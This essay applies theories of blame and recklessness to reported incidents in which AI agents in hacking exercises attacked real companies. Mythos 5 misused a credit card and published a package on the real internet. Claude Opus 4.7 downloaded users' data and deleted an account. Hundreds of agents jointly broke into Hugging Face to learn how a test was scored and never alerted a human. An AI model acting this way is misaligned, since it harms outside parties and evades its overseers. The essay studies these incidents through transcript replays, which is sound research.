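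The bias may be a bad habit, which would be more innocent than a convenient belief. Many of the environments in which Anthropic trains its models are simulations, so a model may learn to assume that it is in one whenever it is unsure. But training also contained examples of a worse inference. In one training task, Mythos 5 noted that using a colleague's credit card without clear authorization might be financial misuse, then used it because the environment was a sandbox anyway. The model was right about the sandbox, but concluding that it can do what it likes because the environment is probably fake is dangerous whenever the environment is real.

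Anthropic found no single root cause, but it did find that in training the final version of Mythos 5, it had left out some environments designed to teach models to respect boundaries, partly because it was unsure of their quality. It now calls this a mistake that probably contributed to the model's behavior. The omission matters for the company's responsibility, whether or not the model is also responsible.

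The last possibility is that the model registered a real chance of harming outsiders and went ahead anyway. In this case, its mistake excuses it least. Someone who thinks there is a 5% chance that a crate contains a person, and pushes the crate off a roof to save time, can't defend himself by saying that it was probably empty. The model is more to blame because it had itself written that the upload would not be okay on the real internet.

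If the answers to the follow-up questions are reliable, the model was most aware of the risk when it committed to the plan and barely aware of it when it published the package. The strongest case would then be for blaming it for the decision, and blame for the upload would derive from that. But the questions may have made the model think about risks it was otherwise ignoring, so the 88% may overstate its awareness even at the start.

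### "Biased", "reckless" and "negligent"

Anthropic uses all three words about Mythos 5. In ordinary usage, a biased judge leans to one side more than the evidence warrants, whether or not they realize it or want to. The evidence supports "biased" in that sense. Anthropic's definition is narrower: models interpret evidence selectively "in ways that favor justifying their actions". This wording suggests a motive, and the evidence for a motive is weaker.

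The company counts a model as reckless if it tends to keep trying to solve its task even when this could lead to harm. This is broader than the usual meaning because it doesn't require the model to be aware of the risk. We normally call people reckless only if they were aware of a risk and took it anyway, which is also roughly what the Model Penal Code requires. Mythos 5 met the ordinary definition when it wrote that the upload might be a real attack and soon carried on. It is much less clear that it met that definition when it published the package, if by then it no longer registered any risk.

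"Negligent" applies more easily, because it doesn't depend on what the model was aware of. Mythos 5 never systematically tested whether the internet was real, and Anthropic points out that much of what it did, such as searching for cryptocurrency, would be unlikely in an exercise like this. A careful agent would have checked. Calling the model negligent still assumes that we can hold it to a standard of care. Keshet would deny this, and Fleig-Goldstein would allow it only if the model had some commitment to that standard.

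A model whose reasoning gradually removes its doubts about a risk could go from being reckless about that risk to being negligent about it. It would be odd to blame the model less because it had reasoned its doubts away.

### Claude Opus 4.7 and the wrong company

Claude Opus 4.7 made a different mistake when its task was to break into a fictional company's chat application and find a user's name. After failing for a long time, it came across a real company with a nearly identical name and attacked that company instead. In the run that Anthropic examined most closely, it downloaded users' data and deleted an account. In its reasoning, it described the website and the users as real.

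When researchers asked during the attack whether this was a real operating company, the model said yes 89% of the time. When asked whether it was authorized to access the system, it said yes 75% of the time. It usually guessed that the organizers had an arrangement with the company, since the site was reachable from the exercise and had the right name. The model attacked the same company in three other runs. According to Open Magazine's *CLAUDE FOUND THE INTERNET*, in two of these four runs it reasoned that the organizers must have included the company deliberately.

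Editing the transcript showed that the model's belief about whether access was permitted mattered more than its belief about whether the site was real. In unedited replays, the model engaged with the real site about 69% of the time. Adding a registration record for a business that had existed for years left this at about 67%. Adding a banner saying that access was not permitted cut it to about 23%, and nearly all of the remaining engagement involved only reading data. A more forceful note from the operator reduced it to zero.

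The model's belief that it had permission affects how much it is to blame, and would be a good excuse if it was reasonable. A removal man sent to clear out the Harris house might find another Harris family's door open and load their furniture into his van. He knows that real people live there, but he isn't a thief, because he thinks they want their furniture moved. He should still have checked the address. Similarly, the Code's trespass offense would not cover someone who sincerely thought they had permission.

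The model's reasoning questioned whether it had permission in only 1.5% of replays. When researchers asked who had granted the authorization and whether it covered a real company's live system, the model conceded every time that its actions weren't permitted. The question was leading, so these answers don't show that the model had known all along, but they suggest it could have reached the right answer by asking itself something fairly obvious.

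Anthropic calls this conduct reckless as well. Whether it was depends on how confident the model was. In one follow-up answer, it put the probability that it was authorized at 95%. But when researchers asked what the system was, it gave an average probability of 25% that the system belonged to a real company with no connection to the exercise. The model was reckless if it went ahead believing there was a one in four chance of attacking a stranger, but careless if it never considered that possibility until researchers asked.

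### The research model that stood down

The third case involved an internal research model about as capable as Mythos 5. Its assigned target shut down partway through the exercise. The model searched for it, reached the real internet, and tested whether what it had found was real. It concluded that it was inside a replica of the entire internet, assumed neighboring systems were other contestants' targets, and broke into one of them. Later it recognized the name of a real company, declared the company out of scope, and stopped attacking it.

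When Anthropic replayed the transcript from that point, the model stood down within ten actions only 5.5% of the time, although the original run looks like an agent whose awareness of a boundary worked as it should. Replacing the company's name with a fictional one reduced the rate to 0%. The rate was also 0% when Anthropic inserted a statement into the model's reasoning that the internet was simulated, but 100% with a statement that the situation was real. A neutral insertion gave 14%, so some of the effect may have come from simply interrupting the model's reasoning.

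The model's belief was therefore decisive once its reasoning stated it outright, but merely seeing the evidence rarely had that effect. In Fischer and Ravizza's terms, the model could react to the fact that its target was real, but it was bad at recognizing that fact. Separate instances judged 66% of the evidence from its testing to be a sign of the real internet, while the original reasoning judged 31% that way.

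A stopping rate of 5.5% is less alarming if the model gets many chances to stop. If every ten actions gave it an independent 5.5% chance, the probability of stopping within a hundred actions would be 1 − 0.945¹⁰, or about 43%. But if the same misreading carried over from one action to the next, the model might never stop. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth. Either way, the model's restraint in the original run depended a good deal on luck, so we should be equally cautious about praising or condemning an agent for a single run.

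The model also seems to have accepted the rule. When asked whether it would continue if it knew for certain that its target was real, it said no in 225 of 300 answers. In 210 of those, it continued the task anyway, usually by arguing that the target was simulated or by doing something more limited. The decoder's output showed consistent signs of rationalization in 10 of the 210, and no reliable signs in answers where the model accepted that the target was real and chose to stop. This comparison makes the finding a little more convincing than a similar one for Mythos 5, where the decoder's output might only have described an argument the model was writing out.

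The model's lack of an approved way to give up also mattered. When researchers told it that it could end a broken task without penalty, it did so every time within four turns of finding its target gone. In the fourth incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abort its task, failed because of another misconfiguration, and tried seven more times before the run ended. It also broke into a third party's system. Being unable to end a task puts pressure on an agent, though it doesn't force the agent to attack anyone. That pressure should count in the agent's favor on any theory where blame depends on how hard it was to do the right thing.

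Nearly all of this evidence comes from Anthropic, which built the models. Anthropic has published the Mythos 5 transcript so that others can check its analysis, and has agreed to an independent investigation by METR, initially for eight weeks, with access to transcripts and staff. A separate METR review from October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), relied solely on the company's August risk report, so it is not an independent check on what the models believed during the incidents.

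### What the agents at Hugging Face wrote about authorization

METR staff had already helped investigate the break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face. Fortune (2026) reports that the main part of the attack began on July 8 and peaked between July 11 and 13. Unlike Mythos 5, these agents had little doubt that they were dealing with a real company.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had shared on an unauthorized message board. Each agent was supposed to work alone, breaking into a test program by exploiting one specified weakness. The instructions made clear that no other method would count. Many of the tasks were impossible. About 1,200 agents found the message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack, mostly hoping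 to learn how the test was scored.

Wijk and colleagues found strong evidence that agents often recognized that what they were doing was unintended. They found no case in which an agent concluded that attacking Hugging Face was part of its task. One agent wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another acknowledged that the attack was outside the intended scope, then added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

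The agent that wrote about the target server recognized unprompted that it lacked permission, while Opus 4.7 conceded this only when researchers questioned it. In law, knowing that one lacks permission is usually enough, at least for a person. Volitionists would look more closely at the agent that wrote "We should continue," because an agent that thinks it should continue, all things considered, is not acting against its own judgment, however bad its reasons. A quality-of-will theorist would have no difficulty blaming this agent, because treating other agents' participation as a reason to break into a company's systems shows how little it cared about the company's interests.

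Ethical concerns occasionally changed what the agents did. One agent decided to stay out of the attack because it was malicious. Another decided not to restart or delete Hugging Face's servers, but kept using credentials it had no right to use. A third asked the others whether it could email the owner of a private dataset, and an agent vetoed the idea as social engineering (manipulating a person to gain access). The agent that vetoed the email had earlier found the stolen credentials and the first way into Hugging Face's servers. It could evidently act on a boundary when it treated one as binding.

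These exceptions make it likely that the agents' awareness could affect what they did. They don't show whether awareness was outweighed or played no part in the hundreds of agents that carried on. To find out, researchers would have to replay those agents' transcripts with the relevant thoughts removed or strengthened, as Anthropic did with its own models. Wijk and colleagues couldn't do this for the research model that made up about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had restricted access to it after the incident.

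Their finding about awareness also rests on automated classifiers run over only 10 to 30 transcripts, too few to turn "often" into a reliable percentage. They depended heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, and other instances of that model had taken part in the attack. The reviewing model tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reviewing, which may have made their reasoning look more innocent than it was.

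California's lawsuit depends on what OpenAI knew, and we couldn't learn that even from a precise figure for the agents. A search of all the transcripts found no case in which an agent tried to alert a human to what was going on, and only three to six in which one considered it.
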